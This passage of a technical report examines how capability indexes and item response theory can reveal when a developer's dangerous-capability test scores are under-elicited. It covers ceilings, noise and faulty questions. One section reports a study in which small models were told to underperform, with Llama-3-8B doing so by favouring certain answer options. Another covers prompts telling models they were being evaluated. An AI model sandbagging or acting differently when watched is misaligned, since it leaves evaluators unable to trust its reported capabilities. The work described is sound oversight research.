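The four-axis version predicted withheld scores better than a single axis did. But only 6% of its table was filled in, and repeated runs settled on different axes until the researchers added assumptions, including that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. That assumption is sensible for tracking progress but awkward for auditing, because it builds into the prediction the improvement that the auditor wants to verify. One-axis indexes need fewer assumptions but lose more detail.

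### Predictions for a new, hard test

Dangerous-capability tests are often new and hard, and Ho and colleagues warn that the index probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Few models have done well on them yet, so most scores fall on what Ho and colleagues call the "flat part of the sigmoid". The difficulty estimates for these tests are also much less certain than those for other tests.

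If the index overestimates a test's difficulty, its predictions will be too low, and a checker may miss a reported score that is also too low. Suppose the imaginary test with slope 0.2 has a true difficulty of 145, but the index puts it at 150. A model of ability 150 should score 73%, but the index will predict 50%. If poor elicitation leads the developer to report 50%, the residual is zero and the checker sees nothing wrong. An honest report of 73% would stand out because it is 23 points above the prediction.

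The slope causes even more trouble. When a test has few informative scores, the Bayesian model relies partly on the slopes of the other tests, which differ widely. Suppose the only useful evidence is that a model of ability 140 scored 2%. That score gives no reason to prefer one slope over another, but the expected score at ability 165 is 13% with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and 80% with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21.

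Cybench was one of the 38 tests in the 2025 paper, but most of its scores were low and close together, so the good average fit on other tests is weak evidence of how well the index predicted hacking scores. Mythos Preview got a perfect score the following April. Models took little more than a year to pass through the middle range of scores, where the prediction could have been tested.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

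The general index contains almost no cyber tests, so Epoch AI builds its Cyber ECI separately. It adds 34 cyber tests to the table and refits everything with the older least-squares method. Then it holds each test's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates every model's ability from the cyber tests alone.

Epoch AI scales its domain indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The Cyber ECI can show that one model, or one developer's models, stands out from the rest. But if every developer under-elicited its cyber tests to the same degree, the scaling would hide the shortfall.

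A checker also has to leave the suspect score out of the index used to predict it. Epoch AI publishes a domain index for any model with at least two tests in the domain. Suppose a model has exactly two, with the same difficulty and slope, and its developer reports a properly elicited 73% on one and an under-elicited 50% on the other. A least-squares fit to both scores gives an ability that predicts about 62% on each test. The under-elicited score is then only about 12 points below its prediction, compared with 23 points if the index used only the other score.

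The component tests use different scoring rules. OpenAI counts a cyber range as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, while most other scores come from single attempts. This difference has a limited effect because each test has its own difficulty, and a generous rule makes the test easier. Changing the rule within one test would cause a bigger problem. When OpenAI rebuilt its capture-the-flag suite, Epoch AI avoided this problem by treating the old and new versions as separate sets of results.

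Epoch AI also lowered the ceilings of two tests by hand. It set CyberGym's at 95% because it found that about 5% of the flaws had descriptions that were too vague. It suspected that even 95% was too high. For ExploitGym, it chose 65% and found that any ceiling from 50% upwards gave similar results. The general formula has no term for a ceiling, so an analyst has to make adjustments like these before fitting it.

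Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the cyber trend rests largely on four sets of results: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's test of flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Cybench and CyberGym added little because they were saturated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months, which overlaps Mythos Preview's. AISI saw the same jump in the length of cyber tasks that models could complete. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models then went well beyond that trend.

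A lead like this is not necessarily an anomaly. According to Epoch AI, the general ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the cyber index rises at a similar pace, a seven-month lead is about 8 points. A model whose general index was also 8 points ahead would have the cyber scores that the outside check predicts. Anthropic's measurements suggest that some of the jump was in general capability.

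### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly Anthropic's private ones. Few tests and models appear in both the public and private data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores.

Anthropic used the AECI to check whether its models were improving faster than before. It split the trend at each of three earlier models and divided the slope after the split by the slope before it. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the model used. Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend, though the interval was wide.

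The uncertainty interval for Mythos Preview's index score was wide because most of the tests were too easy for the model. Only tests near a model's own level can measure its ability precisely, and Anthropic had few of them. It estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the tests, so each result depended on whether the sample included the few hard tests.

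Uncertainty about a model's ability makes its predicted score uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 was narrow, from 145.3 to 148.5, but on the imaginary test with difficulty 145 and slope 0.2 it still gives expected scores from 52% to 67%, before adding any noise in the test itself. For a leading model with a wider interval, a checker may be able to rule out only a very low score.

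Unlike Anthropic, outsiders cannot use its private tests, add harder ones, or reproduce the AECI. A developer could make outside checks stronger by publishing its predicted score for each dangerous-capability test alongside the actual score.

### Can an index be proof against saturation?

Epoch AI called the ECI "Saturation-proof" at its launch, in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. As older tests reach their ceilings, harder ones take their place, and models scored on both link the two. The index has kept rising. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

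This defence holds only while somebody keeps writing tests that are hard enough. Anthropic's experience shows that without them, the index still gives an estimate for a leading model, but the interval around it widens.

Even a perfect index cannot make a test more sensitive to ability near its ceiling. On the imaginary test, a model of ability 165 should score 98.2% and one of ability 174 should score 99.7%, so a 9-point rise in the index adds only 1.5 percentage points to the score. WeirdML has a gentler slope and would still separate the same two models by about 8 percentage points, with expected scores of 83% and 91%. How long a test remains usefully predictable depends on its slope and difficulty.

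If the formula assumes too high a ceiling, the resulting false alarms also get worse as the index rises. On the virology test, Mythos 5.1 only matched Mythos Preview's score of about 58%. Suppose the later model was 6 index points more capable and the test's slope was 0.1. The formula would predict about 71%, so Mythos 5.1's score would look 13 points too low. If the test's actual ceiling is near 60%, that gap would grow with each more capable model, however carefully Anthropic tested it.

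## How large must a shortfall be before a test can show it?

The size of shortfall a test can show depends mostly on the score the checker expects. On a test of 40 equally hard questions with a slope of 0.21, the slope Epoch AI estimated for ARC-AGI, a shortfall of about 4 index points will usually show if the expected score is 50%. Four points is three or four months of progress at the general ECI's recent pace. If the expected score is 98%, the shortfall has to reach about 8 points, and if the expected score is 2%, no shortfall is large enough to show.

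### From noise in a score to uncertainty in ability

Any noise in a score makes the ability inferred from it uncertain, and the uncertainty is greater where the curve is flatter. If *p* is the score as a fraction, the steepness of a logistic curve is slope × *p* × (1 − *p*). With a slope of 0.21, one extra index point adds 5.25 percentage points to a score of 50% but only 0.21 to a score of 99%.

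Dividing the noise by the steepness converts it into index points:

uncertainty in ability = noise in the score / (slope × *p* × (1 − *p*))

If the noise were 2 percentage points at every score, the uncertainty would be 0.4 index points at 50% and almost 10 at 99%. Real noise shrinks towards 0% and 100%, as the ECI's noise formula assumes. The next table uses that formula with a noise level of 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at a score of 50%.

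| Score | Percentage points gained per index point | Noise in the score (percentage points) | Uncertainty in ability (index points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.25 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 0.21 | 2.0 | 9.6 |

As the score rises from 50% to 99%, the noise shrinks to a fifth, but the curve becomes 25 times flatter, so the uncertainty grows fivefold. The formula gives the same uncertainty at 5% as at 95%, and at 1% as at 99%.

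These figures are calculated as if the curve were a straight line over the width of the noise, which is a poor approximation near the ends. A score of 97% implies an ability 5.3 index points below the one implied by 99%, but a score of 101% is impossible. A score of 99% therefore sets a fairly firm lower limit on ability and hardly any upper limit, and a score of 1% does the opposite. If a model should score about 99%, a reported 99% rules out a large shortfall, but if it should score about 1%, a reported 1% is compatible with a shortfall of any size.

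Ihle and Bynke's *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a test to a sensor that responds only within a certain range. Its example is the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems. A hypothetical score of 50% would put a model's ECI at 161.6 ± 0.75, and a hypothetical 95% would put it at 176 ± 4. The uncertainty grows more than fivefold, compared with 2.3 times between the same scores in the table, because Ihle and Bynke assumed the same noise at every score. They warn that this assumption is poor near the ends of the curve, where real scores scatter less. If the noise shrank there, as it does in the ECI, the uncertainty would grow from 0.75 to only about 1.7.

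WeirdML has a gentler slope (0.08) than ARC-AGI, so it is less precise in the middle of the range and more precise higher up. If both have a noise level of 0.1, the uncertainty for a model whose ability equals their shared difficulty of 145.4 is 5.0 index points on WeirdML and 1.9 on ARC-AGI. The uncertainties are about equal at an ability of 163, and at 175 they are 9 points on WeirdML and 21 on ARC-AGI.

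### How much 40 questions can measure

Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, gives the same kind of result. Each question contributes information equal to slope² × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the tested AI model's chance of answering it correctly, so a question that the model is almost certain to pass or fail adds almost nothing. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) gives the standard error of the ability estimate as 1 divided by the square root of the test information, which is the sum over all questions.

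For a test of 40 equally hard questions with a slope of 0.21, the test information is 0.44 when a model scores 50%, so the standard error is 1.5 index points. At 98%, the information falls to 0.035 and the standard error rises to 5.4. Measuring a model as precisely at 98% as at 50% would take about 510 questions. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so some of its scores come from the steeper part of a curve.

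### A model reported 5 points too low

Suppose a developer reports a model's ability as 5 index points below its real level, and the model takes the 40-question test. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) also has 40 tasks, though they vary widely in difficulty. A 5-point shortfall lowers the log-odds of the score by 5 × 0.21 = 1.05, wherever the model is on the curve.

| Predicted score | Expected right answers | Score if 5 points too low | Expected right answers | Gap in standard errors |
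|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 26% | 10.4 | 3.0 |
| 98% | 39.2 | 94.5% | 37.8 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 0.7% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When the predicted score is 50%, the shortfall lowers the model's score by nearly ten right answers. A checker who flags any model with 14 or fewer right answers would wrongly flag a properly tested model 4% of the time and catch this shortfall 93% of the time.

When the predicted score is 98%, a model with the shortfall misses about two questions instead of about one. A checker who flags three or more misses would catch the shortfall only 38% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. Flagging two or more misses would catch the shortfall more often, but it would also flag 19% of properly tested models.

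When the predicted score is 2%, a properly tested model gets no questions right 45% of the time. With the shortfall, that rises to 75%. The checker can't flag a score of zero because properly tested models often get it, and no lower score is possible.

The checker flags a score only if a properly tested model would score that low less than 5% of the time. The last column of the next table gives the size of shortfall that the checker would flag four times in five.

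| Predicted score | Flag if right answers are at most | Shortfall needed (index points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | – | None is enough |
| 10% | 0 | 14 |
| 20% | 3 | 7 |
| 50% | 14 | 4 |
| 90% | 32 | 5 |
| 98% | 37 | 8 |
| 99% | 37 | 12 |

These are best cases because they include only chance variation in right and wrong answers. They also assume the checker knows the model's ability exactly, but even a narrow ECI interval, like the one for OpenAI's o3, adds about one index point of uncertainty.

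Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested a check that allows for these limits. They re-estimated a model's ability from 40 questions and flagged a change only if it exceeded the smallest gap that 40 questions could detect at that ability. They ran the check on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, using a prompt that told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the prompt applied to every question, the check flagged 84% of runs.

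Those changes were large, with a median of 1.69 on a log-odds scale, against 1.05 for the 5-point shortfall above, though the comparison is loose because HarmBench's questions differ in slope. When the instruction covered only some of the questions, ability shifted by 0.24 to 0.35, which is about one standard error on the 40-question test at its most precise. The check also compares a model with its own earlier results, so an outsider who has only a predicted ability would do somewhat worse.

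### Why the floor is worse than the ceiling

The information formula is symmetric between floor and ceiling, but a shortfall always lowers a score, and a model near the floor has almost no room to fall. If the report for a model expected to score 98% were 30 index points too low, the model would score about 8%, getting 37 of the 40 questions wrong, which is too many to attribute to chance. For a model expected to score 2%, the same shortfall would lower the expected number of right answers from 0.8 to roughly zero. On 40 questions, a score of zero is surprising only if the expected score is above about 7%.

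Some shortfalls are large enough to show at the ceiling. Google DeepMind's one-attempt score on its test of AI research skill was far below its later several-attempt score. On a test with a slope of 0.21, a gap like that would amount to 13 index points and lower an expected score of 98% to 77%, or about nine misses in 40.

Being unable to detect a shortfall near the floor is harmless only if the prediction is right. A model that really would score 2% has little capability for the test to miss, but scores on long hacking tasks can leave the floor within one generation of models, before the curve would predict the rise. If a model could pass half of a test on which the curve predicts 2%, a score of 0% from weak elicitation would still agree with the prediction.

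Multiple-choice tests are a possible exception, because guessing gives a score of about 10% on ten-option questions. A model that scores well below 10% has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. Clinicians use the same reasoning to detect some patients who fake their symptoms.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, looked for this pattern by telling three small models to underperform on 500 such questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it by concentrating its answers on options E and F, regardless of the right answer, so it scored 33 percentage points higher than usual on physics questions whose answer was E.

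Two of the three models could avoid right answers when Cacioli asked for the least likely option, and one of them scored 2.4% in economics. Larger models might do the same when told only to underperform, but evaluators cannot rely on that. Hacking tasks have no equivalent of a below-chance score, because a model that retrieves the wrong text cannot score below zero.

### Faulty questions and uneven set-ups

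Near the ceiling, a flag depends on two or three misses, so a few faulty questions can make it unreliable. Suppose 2 of the 40 questions have wrong answer keys. A properly tested model that gets 98% of the sound questions right will miss 2.8 questions on average, more than the 2.2 misses that a 5-point shortfall would cause on a sound test. A checker who doesn't know about the faulty questions and flags three or more misses will raise a false alarm 54% of the time instead of 5%. A 30-point shortfall would still be obvious, because the model would get only about 3 questions right.

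Real tests can contain far more than 5% faulty questions. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review apparent mistakes by GPT-5.6-Sol. On three question sets drawn from public sources, the physicists traced 148 of 152 to a faulty question or a faulty grader. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. Some of that rise comes from the method, because the physicists checked only questions the model had got wrong on every attempt and removed the faulty ones.

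Faults in a test can also hide differences between models. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, GPT-5.6-Sol led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 32% to 18% before Ansari and colleagues' review and by 88% to 55% after it. Most of the change came from the grading. With the original problem statements and the reviewers' own reference answers, GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 problems they reviewed.

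Finding a test's faulty questions does not settle where its ceiling is, because models can still pass some of them. OpenAI reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems. Its automated pipeline flagged 200 (27.4%) as broken, and human reviewers identified 249. If models could not pass any of the 200 flagged tasks, the ceiling would be about 73%, but the best models already pass 80.3%.

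At the floor, a broken task gets the same score as a hard one. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of command-line tasks that no model could complete, recommends that testers report whether a known solution passes, whether an empty solution fails and whether the model could reach the tools it needed.

Differences in set-up also make a shortfall harder to detect. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers eight cybersecurity tests with 48,662 questions in total. When the researchers varied the evaluation settings, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one test.

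Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in a minimal set-up and 34.9% in one with more features. On a test with a slope of 0.21, that difference would look like a shortfall of 5.6 index points. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained in the set-up with more features, scored 34.4% there and 31.4% in the minimal one, so no single correction would suit both models.

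Sometimes a checker wants to find this difference, because a developer that chose a poor set-up has elicited its model badly. But the residual would be the same if the developer's set-up were ordinary and the earlier models' scores came from unusually good set-ups.

### What more questions and more runs can fix

A tester who wants a more precise score can add questions or repeat the existing ones. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give a formula that separates the two effects:

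variance of the score = between-question variance / *n* + within-question variance / (*n* × *T*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *T* is the number of runs. Between-question variance arises because a model does consistently better on some questions than others, and within-question variance because it can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. More questions shrink both parts, while more runs shrink only the within-question part.

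On the 40-question test, a single run at 50% has noise of 7.9 percentage points. If each kind of variance makes up half the total, ten runs reduce the noise to 5.9 points. Asking 400 different questions once reduces it to 2.5 points with the same number of attempts. An outside check can exclude some of the between-question variance, because earlier models answered the same questions and the fitted curve already reflects how hard they are. The between-question variance that remains comes from the new model's particular strengths and gaps.

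The value of repeated runs depends on how consistent the model is. Mustahsan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search 64 times on the hardest questions in GAIA, a test for AI assistants that use tools. It scored 6.6%, and about 70% of the variance was within questions, so a single run gave very little information. A small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) was much more consistent. Over eight runs of 128 tasks, it never solved 83 of them and always solved 10. Two sessions of four runs gave 103 and 97 successes in 512 attempts each. This close agreement shows that the agent is consistent, but not that its score is close to what it could achieve with better elicitation.

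Two sets of questions with the same average score can differ in how much a model's answers vary from run to run. In work for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of variance for 22 models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Their answers to a given table problem varied less from run to run, so repeated runs would help more with the arguments.

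Repeated runs can help a lot at the ceiling if the misses are random. Over ten runs of the 40-question test, a model expected to score 98% would miss about 8 of 400 attempts, and one reported 5 points too low would miss about 22, a gap five times the noise. If the model misses the same questions every time, ten runs provide almost no more information than one.

Small differences take many runs to detect. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores from identical runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. On one task, two runs of the same model produced the same first 93 tokens, but then one searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. The researchers calculated that, with typical noise, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points four times in five takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting a difference of 1 percentage point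 takes 36. On a test with a slope of 0.21 and an expected score of 99%, a 5-point shortfall lowers the score by 1.8 percentage points, though scores that close to the ceiling usually vary less between runs.

Neither remedy reduces the scatter of honestly tested models around the curve. At a score of 50%, chance alone would produce a scatter of 10 percentage points on a 25-question test. If models scatter that widely on a 1,000-question test, its total score is no better for detecting a shortfall than the score on a 25-question test with no noise except chance.

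The same scatter limits how much extra questions help at the floor. With 400 questions instead of 40, a model expected to score 2% should get 8 right, and would be very unlikely to score zero through bad luck on the questions alone. But under the ECI's noise formula, a noise level of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points at an expected score of 2%, so a properly tested model could easily score close to zero however many questions the test had.

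## Does modelling each question separately recover the lost signal?

Modelling each question separately recovers part of the signal that a total score loses near the floor or the ceiling. The total mixes questions that still separate the models with questions that every model passes or every model fails. Item response theory (IRT) distinguishes these by estimating each question's difficulty, but it helps little when a test has no questions that are hard for the models.

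### Three formulas for one question

IRT applies to single questions the same kind of curve that Epoch AI fits to whole tests. The one-parameter version gives each question only a difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The two-parameter version adds a slope for each question, which specialists call its discrimination:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

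The three-parameter version also adds a guessing rate:

chance of success = guessing rate + (1 − guessing rate) / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

On a four-option question with a 25% guessing rate, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, compared with 50% on an open-ended question with the same slope. Because some correct answers are lucky guesses, the four-option question also gives 40% less information about that model's ability.

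In the one-parameter version, two models that take the same questions and get the same total receive the same ability estimate, whichever questions they passed. This version can therefore change the gaps between models but not their order. In the two-parameter version, each right answer counts in proportion to the question's slope. On a test with 15 questions, four with a slope of 0.5 and eleven with a slope of 0.1, a model that passes the four steep questions and four of the others has a weighted total of 2.4. A model that passes only the eleven shallow questions has a weighted total of 1.1, so it ranks lower despite three more right answers.

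Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the versions on eight safety tests. Within each test, the questions' slopes differed by a factor of about ten, and the one-parameter version fitted clearly worse. Adding a guessing rate improved the fit on only one test, which is unsurprising because the models wrote free-text replies instead of choosing from options. A guessing rate should matter more on multiple-choice biology questions.

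### A hundred questions, of which fifteen separate the models

Suppose a group of models takes a test of 100 questions, and two of them score 88 and 91.

| Questions | Number | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by every model | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Passed by some models | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| Passed by no model | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 91 |

On the 15 questions that separate the models, the scores are 53% and 73%. The gap has grown from 3 percentage points to 20, but the models still differ by only three questions. Question-level results show which questions carry the signal, but they add no new attempts.

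Per-question models do give a better estimate of the noise. An analyst who treats all 100 questions as equally uncertain would put the standard error of the gap at about 4.3 questions. If the other 85 results never change, the standard error is about 2.6. The gap therefore rises from 0.7 to 1.2 standard errors, which is still too small to show that B is better.

Comparing the models question by question gives the same answer. If B passed everything A passed and three more, they disagree on only three questions. When two equally good models disagree on three questions, the same model passes all three a quarter of the time. At the other extreme, A and B could disagree on 11 questions, with B passing seven and A four. Equally good models would split at least that unevenly 55% of the time.

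A later model that passes all 15 questions scores 95. Its answers give only a lower limit on its ability, as they would without item response theory (IRT).

### Questions that everyone passes or everyone fails

To estimate a question's difficulty, IRT needs some models that pass it and some that fail. Suppose 20 models, all of ability 150, fail a question with a slope of 0.2. For several possible difficulties, the next table gives the chance that all 20 fail and the expected number of passes for a later model of ability 175 on five such questions.

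| Difficulty | Chance that all 20 models fail | Expected passes out of 5 at ability 175 |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 8% | 4.8 |
| 170 | 70% | 3.7 |
| 180 | 95% | 1.3 |
| 190 | 99% | 0.2 |

A higher difficulty always fits the 20 failures better, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. For a question that every model passes, it is minus infinity. Analysts keep the estimate finite by adding a prior, an assumption about how difficult questions usually are. In this example, difficulties of 170 and 190 fit the failures almost equally well, so the prior determines whether a checker expects the new model to pass about four of the five questions or none.

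The alternative is to leave such questions out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped 188 of their 5,255 questions because models had not answered them or had all given the same result. That does no harm when the aim is to compare the models already tested, but a forecast for a stronger model depends on the questions that no model has passed yet.

Slopes can be unreliable too, because an AI test has only a few dozen or a few hundred models to estimate them from, while a human exam may have thousands of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated slope on one set of harmful requests and 38% on another. With a prior on the slopes and on each question's overall pass rate, they kept 68% and 76%. A ranking that depends on the weights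 of a few steep questions therefore needs this kind of check before anyone trusts it.

### RAND's analysis of biology tests

RAND, an American research organisation, has applied IRT to tests of dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could help either medicine or weapons. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what test results can show about new AI capabilities. They found that many of the tasks no longer provide useful information, but a set of harder tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risk.

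This is what we would expect from the hundred-question example, and it matters when checking reported scores. Suppose a model of ability 165 takes a test with 80 questions of difficulty 130, 15 of difficulty 165 and 5 that nobody can pass, all with a slope of 0.2. If weak elicitation lowers its ability by 5 points, it loses about 0.1 right answers on the 80 easy questions and 3.5 on the 15 harder ones. If a checker has only the total and treats all 100 questions alike, the loss is about 1.1 standard errors. On the 15 harder questions alone, it is 1.8 standard errors. A checker using those 15 questions would still miss the loss much of the time, but less often than with the total.

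RAND's finding also makes flat total scores harder to interpret, because an average over the whole test understates any gains concentrated in a small group of tasks. How worrying this is depends on the theory linking those tasks to real risk, which we cannot confirm from test scores.

Question-level results can also expose bad questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measured how well each question separates models by correlating success on it with the score on all the other questions. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, one question had a correlation of 0.84. Others were near zero or negative, and a negative correlation means that models that did well on the rest of the test tended to do worse on that question. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many questions with shallow slopes, which separate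 strong and weak models poorly, had wrong answer keys. Removing questions with wrong keys would make a test's ceiling much less uncertain.

### Predicting a test from a few questions

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few questions can estimate a model's ability well enough to predict its scores on tests it has not taken. Their dataset covered 65 models and 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted an item response theory (IRT) formula with several abilities per model to 55 of the models. For each of the other ten, the method chose questions one at a time and then predicted scores on tasks the model had not taken. The average error over 112 such tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128, so the later questions added little.

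The experiment was easier than an outside check. The 55 fitted models had already taken the 112 tasks, so the method had rough estimates of how hard each one was. The split between the 55 and the ten was also random, whereas an outside checker usually has to predict the scores of a model stronger than any before it.

The dataset covers both large commercial models and small open ones. The main analysis leaves out explicit reasoning models, which include the leading models of 2026, but a preliminary analysis by Krumdick and colleagues suggests that the results extend to them. Their example tests cover general knowledge, maths, coding and business, but not dangerous biology or hacking. The result supports the method but provides little evidence of how accurate it would be for a dangerous-capability score.

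Choosing questions to suit each model can also delay a ceiling effect. Hofmann and colleagues tested six models at successive stages of training to see whether their estimated ability kept rising. When each test used ten questions chosen this way, the rank correlation between training stage and estimated ability was 0.76, against 0.48 for an existing method that used ten fixed questions. The gain comes from giving strong models hard questions, so it stops when the pool has none left.

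### Item response scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, predict ability first and then work out the score one question at a time:

ability = *a* × log(computing power) + *b*

score = average over all questions of 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Researchers estimated the difficulty of 37,682 questions using 6,612 checkpoints saved during model training. After that, 50 questions per test were enough to place a new model on the curve.

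For models in training, this method records the probability that the model gives to the correct option, not only whether its answer is right. If that probability rises from 1% to 10%, the model still answers wrongly and its score stays at the floor, but the method records the change. In a simulation with 100 questions, two test-takers were enough to estimate question difficulty well, while using only right and wrong answers required 30 to 60 times as many.

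The simulation assumed that the probabilities were accurate to about one percentage point. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, a tester would have to estimate the probability from repeated runs, and that accuracy takes 2,500 runs when the true rate is 50%. Truong and colleagues made up to 2,500 attempts per question in a separate experiment with 120 questions, but few testers could run that many attempts at a hacking exercise that lasts hours.

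The separate experiment used the chance of success on each question to convert a single-attempt score into a multi-attempt one. It calculated the chance of at least one success on each question, then averaged over all questions. Suppose a model has a 30% chance on half of the questions and 4% on the other half. Its single-attempt score is 17%, and with ten attempts it would score about 65%. If every question were equally hard, the same 17% average would give about 84%. Question-level results would therefore let a checker put Cybench scores from different attempt rules on one scale.

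### Questions that no model has solved

Difficulty estimates from models' answers fail for unsolved questions, but a question's content also gives some idea of how hard it is. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each rubric, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above.

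Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models on the rated questions to find the highest level each could handle on each scale. In their example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls two levels short on the second scale. Predictions built from these ratings beat two standard ways of predicting success from a question's text, with the clearest advantage on new tasks and new tests.

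One of the scales measures volume. A question that asks for ten simple additions and gives credit only if all ten are right is much harder to pass than a single addition, but it requires no better arithmetic. In hacking tests with long chains of steps, this scale would help distinguish tasks that are hard because they are long from tasks that are hard because they need a rare skill.

Such difficulty ratings could show whether the five unsolved questions in the hundred-question test are just beyond today's models or far beyond them. Without the ratings, the answer depends on the prior. Nobody appears to have used ratings this way for a dangerous-capability test. The top rating also has no upper limit, so two questions can both receive it even if one is much harder. A question with a wrong answer key would look moderately difficult, although no model could pass it.

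### Human working time as difficulty

Time horizons also rest on question-level modelling, with human working time in place of estimated difficulty. METR first records or estimates how long skilled people take over each task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the second step, which is to fit, for each AI model, a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of that time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log(time horizon) − log(human time))))

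When a task's human time equals the model's time horizon, the model has a 50% chance of passing. If the slope is 1, the chance is time horizon / (time horizon + human time). A model with a time horizon of 60 minutes would then pass 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks.

The slope here belongs to the AI model, whereas in IRT it belongs to the question. The more useful difference is that a task's difficulty comes from how long it takes people, so a 20-hour task has a finite difficulty even if every AI model fails it.

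The method depends on the time a task takes humans being a good guide to its difficulty for AI. When Fithian relaxed this assumption, the resulting time horizons predicted withheld results better. Fithian recommends publishing any time horizon with plots showing how well human time matches difficulty for AI, especially as task sets come to include longer tasks.

METR's task times are uncertain because each is the average time of successful human attempts, or a rough estimate where nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%, and allowing for uncertainty in the times widens the confidence intervals by 14%.

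A fitted curve can also misrepresent a model when few tasks lie near its 50% success point. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. The curve put its time horizon at 59 minutes, even though it passed most of the one-to-two-hour tasks. The critique also objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from 14 samples.

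### How the task sets ran out

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by late 2025 the best models could do most of them. In its January 2026 update, METR roughly doubled the number of long tasks and expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. It removed 15 tasks, mostly because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or shortcuts that let a model pass without doing the work, and added 73. It then estimated the time horizons again.

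| Model | 170 tasks: minutes (95% interval) | 228 tasks: minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| OpenAI o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

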